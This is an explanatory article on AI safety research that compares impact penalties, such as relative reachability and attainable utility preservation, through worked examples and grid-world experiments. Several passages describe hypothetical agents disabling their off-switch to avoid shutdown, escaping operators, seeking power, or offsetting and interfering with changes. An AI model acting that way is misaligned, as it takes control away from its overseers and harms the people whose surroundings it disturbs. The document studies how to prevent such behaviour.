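# Own-power penalties and world-state side-effect measures compared case by case

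## Side effects, and penalties meant to prevent them

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes although its task did not require the change and its designers did not want it. Side effects usually come from incomplete instructions. Designers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and learns to maximize a numerical reward. That reward rarely accounts for everything the agent might disturb while doing its task. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent changes too much. The penalty can be based on the agent's own ability to achieve goals (an own-power penalty) or on the states of the world, such as which of them the agent can still reach (a world-state measure).

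The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over because the direct route is quicker. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets to short-circuit and walls to damage, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. The agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out, so it may wreck those things for a tiny gain on the task.

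Amodei and colleagues had two reasons to hope for a general remedy. First, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so an unplanned change is more likely to do harm than good. The second reason holds only on average, and the exceptions cause much of the trouble with these penalties.

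### States, rewards and value

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In a simple version of the room, where the robot only has to reach the far door, the state consists of the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. An action is a move open to the agent, and doing nothing for one step is an action called no-op. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy.

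Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 on reaching the door, and the discount factor is 0.9. The straight route takes three steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes five steps and leaves it intact. From the starting square, the straight route is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29, and the detour is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. A well-trained robot therefore breaks the vase, because the straight route is worth 1.39 more. With a discount factor of 1, both routes would be worth 10, and whether the vase broke would depend on chance.

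Value depends on the goal as well as the state. Suppose the household might later ask the robot to put flowers in the vase, again for a reward of 10. The most the robot could collect for a given goal from a given state is called the attainable utility. At the door, two squares from the vase, the attainable utility for the flower goal is 8.1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it is broken. Breaking the vase also cuts the robot off from every state in which the vase is whole. Because the robot loses both power and reachable states, we can't use this example to decide which of the two losses a penalty should track.

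### The penalty and its weight

Most proposals fit a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s at time t. The next state is s_{t+1}, and s′ is the baseline state that the designers compare it with. The deviation measure d quantifies how far apart the two states are. The weight β, which other researchers write as λ or μ, sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

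The penalty's weight must be high enough to protect the vase but low enough to allow useful work. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which a cook cannot make without breaking eggs, an equally irreversible change. A weighted penalty can allow the omelette, whereas a flat ban on irreversible changes would forbid it however large the reward. Suppose that a broken vase and a few broken eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5, penalised once, and that the omelette, like the door, is worth 7.29. The robot takes the detour if half the weight exceeds 1.39, and it cooks if half the weight is less than 7.29. Any weight between about 2.8 and 14.5 makes it do both.

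The robot spares the vase because going around it lowers this sum only slightly. The sum doesn't include the value of vases or eggs. If the vase stood in the only doorway, a robot with a penalty weight of 10 would break it, just as it breaks the eggs.

Finding a good weight is harder than the example suggests. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, treat the weight loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong, and suggest that a designer could start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that the useful range can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may skip it and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

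The experiments support part of the worry. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports that, in a set of game worlds, a penalty weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than 0.1 did, and at higher weights it stopped moving altogether. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each of their test worlds and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. Designers outside a test world have no such score, and if they had one, they could use it as the reward.

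### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline compares the present state of the world with its state when the agent started. This suits a world in which only the agent changes things. An empty office at night comes close, since if a chair has moved by morning, the cleaning robot moved it. But the hands of the office clock also move overnight, without the robot's involvement. With this baseline, the robot may be penalized for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them (interference).

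The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. If someone eats a sandwich while a robot vacuums the room, the missing sandwich adds nothing to the robot's penalty, because it would be gone even if the robot had never moved. This baseline assumes that the world was already on an acceptable course when the agent arrived. As the agent works, though, the real world differs more and more from the baseline, and the agent may be able to lower its penalty by undoing the results of its own task, which is called offsetting.

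The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. If a robot moves a chair to vacuum and a visitor is sitting in it an hour later, the stepwise comparison starts from the room with the visitor in the chair, and the penalty covers only what the robot does next. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly because it fits a world in which people keep adjusting to what the agent has done, and partly because it penalizes each action only once.

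A penalty that compares the state one step after an action with the state one step after doing nothing misses delayed damage. If a robot sets a vase on a moving conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step, so the robot gets no penalty. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the designers simulate what follows if the agent does nothing from then on, once from the state after the action and once from the state after a no-op, and compare the two futures.

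All of this assumes that doing nothing is possible and safe. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can still do harm if it suddenly stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the baseline is a crash at every moment, an agent that spills coffee in the car is not penalized, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A designer could replace the no-op with a policy known to be safe, such as following the road, but someone then has to write that policy for each new task. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that one obstacle to using such measures outside toy environments is that it is unclear what "doing nothing" means in the real world.

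### Counting losses or counting every change

A designer must also decide whether gains count. A decrease-only penalty adds up losses of ability or reachability and treats gains as zero, while an any-change penalty adds up the sizes of both gains and losses. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal falls by 0.2 and its ability to achieve another rises by 0.2, the decrease-only penalty averaged over the two goals is 0.1 and the any-change penalty is 0.2. If the agent picks up a useful key and loses nothing, the decrease-only penalty is 0 and the any-change penalty is positive.

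In their original forms, the best-known world-state measure counts only losses, while the best-known own-power penalty counts both gains and losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli argue for counting gains because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can do more if it escapes, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escape. Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

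Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer can apply either rule, and any of the three baselines, to either measure. An experiment that compares two published penalties may therefore vary the rule, the baseline and the measure at once, so any difference in the agents' behavior may have little to do with the measure.

### From 2016 to 2020

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists side effects among five practical research problems and contains early forms of both world-state measures and own-power penalties. To measure changes in the world, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the present state and the starting state, or between the future under the agent's policy and the future under a passive one. They also considered penalizing the agent's influence. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics,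 even if it never meant to pour the water.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers empowerment as a measure of influence and identifies two problems with it. Empowerment is roughly how much information an agent's choices carry about what happens next. A button that cuts power to a million homes therefore gives an agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. Also, an agent penalized for having options might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

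In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017, manuscript dated 2015), Armstrong and Levinstein worked out the comparison with inaction in more detail. Their baseline was the world in which the AI had never been successfully switched on. To make that world possible in principle, they imagined the starting signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the AI for shifting their probabilities. They reasoned that a very powerful AI could not transform the world without disturbing some of these variables. They also capped the task reward so that no gain on the task could outweigh the penalty for an unlimited impact.

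This kind of distance ignores whether a change can be undone. Methods that protect the route back to the starting state do consider this, but they treat one broken vase and a hundred as equally bad. In June 2018 Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, announced relative reachability, a measure meant to keep the useful part of each approach (Krakovna 2018, in *AI Safety*). It compares the present with the default outcome and adds up how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state. She warned that the measure would miss effects that leave all future options intact, some of which people might care about.

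In the 2018 online essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alexander Turner argued that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, and that the agent's own ability could serve as a proxy for ours. He called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The 2018 version covered all computable goals. By 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had reduced it to a penalty based on a sample of goals, which could be run in a small grid world. It used 30 randomly generated goals by default, though five turned out to be enough.

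Turner's group adopted Krakovna's group's separation of the baseline from the deviation measure, and Krakovna's group adopted Turner's group's stepwise baseline when they revised their paper in 2019.

In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved AUP from worlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions of them, and cut the number of random goals to one. On the task they had used for tuning, the agent earned 98% of the reward and caused just over half the side effects of an agent without a penalty. On another task, it reduced side effects by only a quarter. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna's group, derives a measure close to relative reachability from the idea that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same place later.

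Turner also proposed an own-goal penalty that year. It drops the random goals and penalizes the agent for becoming better able to achieve the goal it already has. Turner was concerned less with side effects like broken vases than with agents that accumulate power, and the title of his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reflects that shift.

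## How the measures are calculated, and how they are related

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how the measures differ. A robot stands on the left or right side of a room, and a vase is either intact or broken, so the room has four states. At each step the robot can cross to the other side, smash the vase from either side, or do nothing. Nobody can mend the vase, and nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

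The robot starts on the left with the vase intact, and its task is to be on the right. At the first step, it could smash the vase, which does nothing for the task, or step to the right, which completes it. If it did nothing, it would still be on the left with the vase intact. The starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines therefore give the same state, so none of the differences below come from the baseline.

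### Unreachability

Both world-state measures rest on reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x; y)}\right]$$

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y under the policy π, 𝔼 is the average over chance events, and the maximum is taken over the agent's policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present state has a reachability of 1, a state one step away has 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With a discount factor of 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever reaches the state.

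Unreachability is one minus the reachability of the baseline state s′ from the present state s:

$$d_{UR}(s; s') = 1 - R(s; s')$$

Once the vase is broken, the robot cannot return to any state with an intact vase, so the unreachability is 1. If the robot steps to the right instead, it can walk back, so the unreachability is 0 without discounting and 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9.

### Relative reachability

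Relative reachability covers every possible state x:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

For each state, the measure takes its reachability from the baseline minus its reachability from the present state, or zero if the difference is negative because the state has become easier to reach. It then averages these values over all the states.

Without discounting, the robot can reach all four states from the baseline but only two after it smashes the vase, so the average loss is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, smashing the vase reduces the reachability of the baseline state from 1 to 0, and of the state with the robot on the right and the vase intact from 0.9 to 0. The two broken-vase states become easier to reach, which counts as zero loss. The average loss is therefore (1 + 0.9) / 4, or 0.475. Stepping to the right gives a penalty of 0.0475,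 because two states are then one step further away.

Krakovna and colleagues' worked example has two vases and a robot that stands still, which again makes four states. Breaking one vase gives a relative reachability penalty of 0.5 and breaking both gives 0.75, while unreachability is 1 in either case. The relative reachability penalty therefore grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less because it halves the number of states the robot can still reach. If a robot breaks ten vases one after another, the tenth adds only about 0.001 to the penalty.

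Averaging over individual states also detects when one loss replaces another. Suppose that the first vase would fall off its shelf and break if the robot did nothing, and that the robot saves it but breaks the second. Either way the robot can reach two states, so a count of reachable states would show no loss. Relative reachability gives 0.25, because the robot can no longer reach the state in which only the first vase is broken.

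This detail takes a lot of computation, because the exact measure needs the reachability for every ordered pair of states. The four-state room has 16 such pairs, but a room with 20 vases and two positions has over two million states and about four trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form is not practical beyond small grid worlds, and they suggest using a set of representative states.

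### The sample-goals penalty

For the sample-goals penalty, the designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect if it takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Turner and colleagues compare this with the same quantity for a no-op, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

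$$r_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The penalty adds up the sizes of all the changes in ability, both gains and losses, and divides the total by what the agent could have collected after doing nothing.

Suppose the designers of the four-state room choose two goals, "vase intact" and "be on the right", and each gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends in a suitable state. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless run of such steps is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The attainable utility for "vase intact" is therefore 10 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. For "be on the right" it is 10 on the right and 9 on the left, because the robot needs a step to get there. From the left, smashing the vase lowers the first value from 10 to 0 and leaves the second at 9, so the average loss is 5 out of a possible 10. Stepping to the right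 changes only the second value, from 9 to 10, for an average change of 0.5.

Turner and colleagues' formula gives slightly different numbers because Q also includes the reward for the state in which the robot acts. That reward is the same whatever the robot does next, so the change comes one step later and shrinks to 0.9 × 10, or 9. The scaling term is 10 + 8.1, or 18.1, and the scaled penalty is 0.50 for smashing the vase and 0.05 for stepping to the right.

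The penalty is scaled because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If the designers gave a reward of 100 per step for each auxiliary goal instead of 1, the goals would be the same, but the unscaled penalty would rise from 9 to 900. The scaling term rises by the same factor and cancels the change. Scaling also limits how large a useful penalty weight, β, can be in some tasks. An agent that finishes the task and ends the episode can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so its scaled penalty is 1. If the reward for finishing is 1, the agent nets 1 − β, so it never finishes when β is above 1.

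The two goals in this example are hand-picked, and one of them mentions the vase. Turner and colleagues drew their goals at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. Random goals also produce a penalty for smashing the vase, though a smaller one. With a discount factor close to 1, the robot can walk to the best state within reach and stay there. The best of four random rewards averages 0.8 and the best of two averages 0.67, so smashing the vase lowers the robot's attainable utility by a sixth, for a scaled penalty of about 0.17. Relative reachability gives 0.5 because it counts every lost state in full, while the penalty from random goals is smaller because a robot that loses its best state can usually fall back on the next-best one.

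On AXRP (2021), Turner said that when he wrote the 2019 paper he had no formal explanation of why random goals work. His informal explanation was that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can do nothing, and one that becomes faster can do most things better.

### Inaction rollouts

The four-state room can show how much delayed damage a rollout adds to the penalty. Suppose the room has a conveyor belt, and a vase on it breaks after two steps unless the robot lifts it off. Right after the robot puts the vase there, the attainable utility for "vase intact" is still 10, because attainable utility assumes the best possible behavior from the next step on, and a robot pursuing this goal would lift the vase off. But the robot's real task gives it no reason to do so.

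An inaction rollout assumes instead that the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues define the rollout value of a state s for a goal x as

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s^{(k)}\big)$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k steps of doing nothing, and Vₓ is the attainable utility for goal x. The rollout value averages what the agent could still attain at each later moment, with more weight on the near future. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The penalty compares rollout values instead of ordinary ones.

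If the robot leaves the vase alone, the rollout value for "vase intact" is 10. If it puts the vase on the belt, the attainable utility is 10 for two steps and 0 after that, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (10 + 9) = 1.9. The loss is 8.1, whereas the one-step comparison found no loss. The same method works for relative reachability, with the reachability of each state in place of attainable utility. For unreachability, Krakovna and colleagues take each state in one future, measure how easily the agent could get from it to the state at the same moment in the other future, and average the results.

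Turner and colleagues used a simpler version. Their agents modeled the action, followed by no-ops up to the ninth time step, and compared the attainable utilities only at that point. This takes less computation but misses anything that happens later, such as a vase on a longer belt that breaks at step 12.

Measuring delayed gains in ability also requires rollouts. Suppose the operators will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of at most 1 for disabling it immediately. A rollout of doing nothing continues into the shutdown, after which the agent can achieve nothing, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the penalty is 10.

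Rollouts require a model that predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model, which is possible in a grid world.

### The own-goal penalty

In 2020, Turner derived the own-goal penalty by making four successive corrections to the sample-goals penalty, with a highly capable agent in mind. He started from a version whose only auxiliary goal was survival, with a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. Survival is a reasonable proxy for power because agents with more resources and fewer threats tend to survive longer.

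A clever agent could break that link. Turner imagined an agent building a machine that watches it and limits it to its original chance of survival whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. The agent could then gain any amount of power without changing its attainable utility for survival. Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary goal with the agent's own goal, because an agent seeks power to do better at that goal and cannot improve at it without raising its measured ability.

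Limiting the reward an agent can attain also limits how well it can do at its actual goal, which is reward minus the penalty. Turner made this point in reply to the objection that the two goals differ, noting that the penalty only ever subtracts, so the most the agent can attain with the penalty never exceeds what it could attain without it.

The second correction concerns reward for ordinary work. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for every dish it washes and the supply of dishes never ends. Washing a dish earns 1 more than pausing, so the Q-values differ by 1 and the robot would be penalized just for working, even though its prospects after this step are the same either way. Turner therefore left out the immediate reward and compared only what the agent could attain from the next state on.

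Turner then changed the scaling term. The original term grows with the agent's ability, so the penalty for a given gain shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. He thought the last gains were the most worrying, because an agent that is already near the maximum may only be able to improve by taking power from people. The new term is the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step.

Finally, Turner stopped counting losses. If a robot's task is to pick up a single coin, then after it has done so there is no coin left to collect, and its ability to earn reward has fallen. A penalty on any change would charge the robot for finishing its job. With all four corrections, the penalty is

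$$\beta\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V(s_\varnothing)],\, 0\big)}{V(s) - Q(s,\varnothing)}$$

V is the attainable utility for the agent's own goal, s_a is the state after the action, and s_∅ is the state after a no-op. The numerator is the ability the agent gains by acting instead of waiting, and the denominator is what it loses by waiting for one step. If it loses nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero, and Turner has the agent do nothing.

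In the four-state room, smashing the vase leaves the attainable utility for "be on the right" at 9, so the own-goal penalty is 0. Stepping to the right, the action the designers wanted, raises it from 9 to 10. The penalty is this increase of 1 divided by the 0.9 the robot would lose by waiting one step (9 − 8.1), or about 1.1, times the weight. The robot still steps right as long as the weight is below 8.1, because being on the right is worth 9 from where it stands.

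The figure of 1.1 does not depend on how large the gain is. Whenever the immediate reward is the same for every action, the agent's best action has a penalty of β / γ. The agent therefore incurs close to the full weight for following its best plan, even when that plan makes it only slightly more capable. To reduce the penalty, it has to choose a plan that increases its ability more slowly.

The table gives each measure's result for the two actions, before multiplying by the weight.

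| Measure | Smash the vase | Step to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, no discounting | 1 | 0 |
| Unreachability, discount 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sample goals, average change | 5 | 0.5 |
| Sample goals, scaled | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Own goal, scaled | 0 | 1.1 |

### The value-difference family

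Relative reachability and the scaled sample-goals penalty give nearly the same results in the table. The match is this close partly because the two hand-picked goals correspond to the two features of the room, but the formulas are also related. Krakovna and colleagues write both as cases of one general form, which they call value-difference measures:

$$d_{VD}(s; s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

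Here x ranges over the things whose value the designers want to track, w is the weight on each, and f determines which changes count. For relative reachability, x ranges over states, V is the reachability of each state, and f keeps only losses. For the sample-goals penalty, x ranges over goals, V is attainable utility, and f is the absolute value.

The other two measures also fit the form, and each tracks a single thing. Unreachability tracks the ability to get back to the baseline state. The own-goal penalty tracks the agent's assigned goal, but its f counts only gains.

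Relative reachability is a kind of attainable utility if there is one goal per state and each goal gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches that state. The attainable utility of such a goal is the discount factor raised to the number of steps needed to reach the state, which is the definition of reachability. Using four such goals in the room and counting only losses gives 0.475 again. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent cannot reach the state twice in the same episode, since repeated rewards would raise the value. Turner and colleagues also call relative reachability a special case of their method, and they expected it to pass all of their tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

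Relative reachability resembles the own-power penalties in more than its formula. It also measures what the agent can do, because the maximum in the definition of reachability is over the agent's own policies. If the robot had glue and could restore the vase perfectly, the penalty for breaking it would be almost zero. Without glue the penalty is 0.5, although the owner has a broken vase in both cases until someone mends it. "World-state measure" is a fair name for what relative reachability tracks, but its value depends on the agent's abilities.

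Filan raised this difficulty with Turner on AXRP, asking why we should measure the robot's loss when a broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer use it. Turner answered that nobody knows how to list everything a person could do, whereas the robot's possible actions are known. He also argued that people's losses are limited if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they really want. He granted that the robot's abilities are an imperfect guide to ours, since a robot might drink more coffee per minute than a person can.

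### The dispute about states

Turner disputes that the two methods are closely related. He defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals, so he argues that world state is the wrong abstraction for it and that physical changes matter only if they affect that ability. He compares rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach with ruining the planet except for what one person needs to survive. The rotation makes every previously reachable state unreachable, so relative reachability treats it as the greatest possible impact, even though ruining the planet is obviously worse for that person.

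We can test this argument by adding a distant star to the four-state room. The star faces one of two ways, and a button turns it but works only at the first step. There are now eight states. If the robot does nothing, it can afterwards reach the four in which the star has not turned. Pressing the button puts all four out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5 without discounting. Smashing the vase puts two of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.25. With the two goals "vase intact" and "be on the right", pressing the button has no penalty, and smashing the vase still has an average penalty of 5.

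So far this supports Turner, but the result changes if the designers draw random goals over all eight states, so that each goal rewards some position of the star along with everything else. For a robot with a discount factor close to 1, the scaled sample-goals penalty is about 0.22 for pressing the button and 0.17 for smashing the vase, so it now has the same fault of penalizing the button more. If the designers instead leave the star out of the description of the states, relative reachability gives 0 for the button and 0.5 for the vase. In this example the ranking depends on whether the description includes the star, and changing the formula does not help.

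Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked with Turner, holds a similar view. He accepts that the explanations behind the two methods are very different, and that Turner's theory of what people find impactful is separate from the method that approximates it. But he does not think that replacing states with goals changes the method much. He agrees that the sample-goals penalty would usually be lower for an action like painting a wall, because most goals do not depend on every detail of the world. Relative reachability would have the same advantage if its states included only the features that matter.

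Krakovna made a related objection, that she expected random goals in the real world mostly to reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that could not perceive air molecules would avoid the problem, but it might also fail to notice poisonous gas. She doubted that any measure could be useful without any information about human values, but choosing a sensible set of goals seemed easier to her than teaching an agent everything people care about.

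Turner replied that the version he had proposed for the real world uses goals defined over the agent's own actions and observations, not over states, so it needs only a model that predicts what the agent will observe. If someone paints part of a wall yellow and a goal favors blue pixels, the agent can look somewhere else and score almost as well. Relative reachability, he argued, needs both a description of the world and a way to tell how far apart two states are. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds in which reaching a similar state earns partial credit, equal to e raised to minus the distance between the two. At a distance of 1, the credit is about 0.37. Someone has to define that distance, and the definition determines whether a turned star counts as a large change or none.

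Turner's version avoids that choice, but the agent's senses then determine what its goals can be about, as the choice of features does in Shah's. A robot that never sees the star has no goals about it, and the same is true of a robot that never detects the gas. Shah and Krakovna therefore have the stronger argument about the sample-goals penalty. The two methods share a formula, and both depend on someone or something picking out the parts of the world that matter.

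Their argument has less force when the set of goals shrinks to one. Turner asked whether survival as the only auxiliary goal would have the air-molecule problem, and Krakovna agreed that it would not. The own-goal penalty goes further in the same direction and differs most sharply from relative reachability. In the four-state room, relative reachability is 0.48 for smashing the vase and 0.05 for stepping to the right, while the own-goal penalty is 0 and 1.1. The baselines cannot explain this reversal, since all three are the same state at the first step. The rule about gains and losses cannot explain it either, since if both measures counted every change, relative reachability would be 0.52 and 0.10, and the own-goal penalty would still be 0 and 1.1.

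## How the measures were tested against each other

The four-state room gives a penalty for each action, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves after learning to balance that penalty against a task. The two groups that proposed the measures have each tested this with both kinds. Krakovna and colleagues published their comparison in 2019, when they revised the relative reachability paper. Turner and colleagues released theirs the same year and presented it at a conference in 2020.

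Both groups used grid worlds, which are small maps of squares on which the agent moves one square per step. Both ran a world from an earlier test suite in which a box can get stuck in a corner. They also ran each other's worlds, one from Krakovna's group with a vase on a conveyor belt and one from Turner's group with an off-switch.

### Twenty-four penalties in the same worlds

Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure, making 24 penalties. They tested unreachability with and without discounting. They did the same for relative reachability, counting either only losses or every change. The sample-goals penalty used the same two counting rules but was always discounted, because the undiscounted calculation had trouble converging. They ran each penalty in three main worlds, one with the box, one with the vase and one with a plate of sushi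 that a customer is about to eat.

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning. Each agent kept a table that estimated, for every pair of state and action, the total reward that would follow from that action. After each move, it adjusted the entry for that state and action toward the reward it had just received plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next state. Each agent began by moving at random. The share of random moves fell to zero over 9,000 episodes (an episode is one run from the start to the goal or the time limit), and the agent then trained for another 1,000 episodes with no random moves.

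The agent had to learn reachability too. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other. Whenever it moved from one state to the next, it recorded the link and updated the shortest routes between every pair of states the link connected. This works only in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The agent used a perfect simulator to find out what would happen after a no-op.

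Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight using a hidden score, on which 1 is the behavior they wanted and 0 is the unsafe behavior, such as pushing the box into the corner. They averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They reported only the results with the best weight for each penalty in each world, so a failure is strong evidence against a penalty because none of the weights they tried worked. A pass is weaker evidence, since a penalty could pass each world with a different weight.

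An agent without a penalty scored 0 in the box world, 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. So only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents damage that the agent would otherwise do. The sushi world tests whether the penalty causes interference, and the vase world tests whether it causes offsetting.

Relative reachability and the sample-goals penalty did equally well, and both passed all three worlds with the stepwise inaction baseline under either counting rule. Undiscounted relative reachability also passed all three with the plain inaction baseline when it counted only losses. Unreachability failed the box world with every baseline because pushing the box in any direction brings the maximum penalty.

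The two measures can be compared most closely where both ran with the same baseline, discounting and counting rule. There are 22 such cases, including those from the off-switch world, where Krakovna and colleagues reported two of the three baselines. The outcome was the same in 21 of them. In the remaining case, relative reachability failed and the sample-goals penalty sometimes succeeded, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems. Swapping one measure for the other therefore almost never changed the outcome in these worlds, while changing the baseline or the counting rule often did.

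### Five worlds and one change at a time

Turner and colleagues used five worlds to test which parts of their own method mattered. In three of them, the agent's shortest path to its reward involves a side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, or disabling an off-switch. The other two test for behavior that a badly designed penalty can cause, such as putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt or blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

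The agent received a reward of 1 for finishing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score, but the agent did not see this deduction. An agent that did both therefore scored −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for standing still. In the off-switch world, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score there is 0.

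The basic agent, model-free AUP, learned by Q-learning, without a simulator. In each trial it received 30 new random goals and learned values for all of them over 6,000 episodes, moving entirely at random for the first 4,000. The researchers varied the discount factor, the penalty weight and the number of goals. Low discount factors made the agent reluctant to move, because its ability to achieve the random goals then depended heavily on which squares were nearby. A discount factor of about 0.996 worked best in the crate world. Performance fell closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the values.

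The full version of AUP reused these learned values but chose its actions by planning nine steps ahead with a perfect simulator, which also let it run inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues then did an ablation, changing one part of the method at a time to see which parts its success depended on. One variant used the starting-state baseline, another used the inaction baseline, and a third counted only losses. Relative reachability also planned nine steps ahead. The table gives the number of worlds in which each agent achieved the best available outcome.

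| Agent | Baseline | Changes counted | Simulator | Worlds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, full version | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| AUP, model-free | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | No | 4 of 5 |
| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Inaction | Gains and losses | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | Yes | 3 of 5 |
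| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| No penalty | None | None | No | 2 of 5 |

### Why relative reachability passed only three

The score of five against three does not by itself show that the sample-goals penalty is the better measure, because relative reachability also differed from the full version of AUP in its baseline and counting rule. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and counted only losses, as in the 2018 version of Krakovna's paper, which did not yet use the stepwise baseline.

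In the ablation, AUP with the inaction baseline failed only the vase world, and AUP that counted only losses failed only the off-switch world. Relative reachability, which had both settings, failed exactly these two worlds, so the settings alone are enough to explain the gap in results.

Turner and colleagues drew the same conclusion. They attributed AUP's better result to its design choices, so they expected relative reachability to pass with the same ones. In the version of the study in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the table has no row for relative reachability. Turner states there outright that it would pass, but reports no new run to support the stronger claim.

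Krakovna's results provide most of the missing evidence. Relative reachability passed the box and vase worlds when it used the stepwise baseline and counted both gains and losses. It also passed the sushi world, which, like the pallet world, tests for interference. With the inaction baseline, still counting both gains and losses, the agent left the off-switch alone. The group could not run the stepwise version there because its rollout calculation assumes a deterministic world, which the off-switch world is not. Krakovna's study did not include the pacing-person world, but relative reachability had already passed it in Turner's. The prediction is very probably right, although neither group tested the exact combination in all five worlds.

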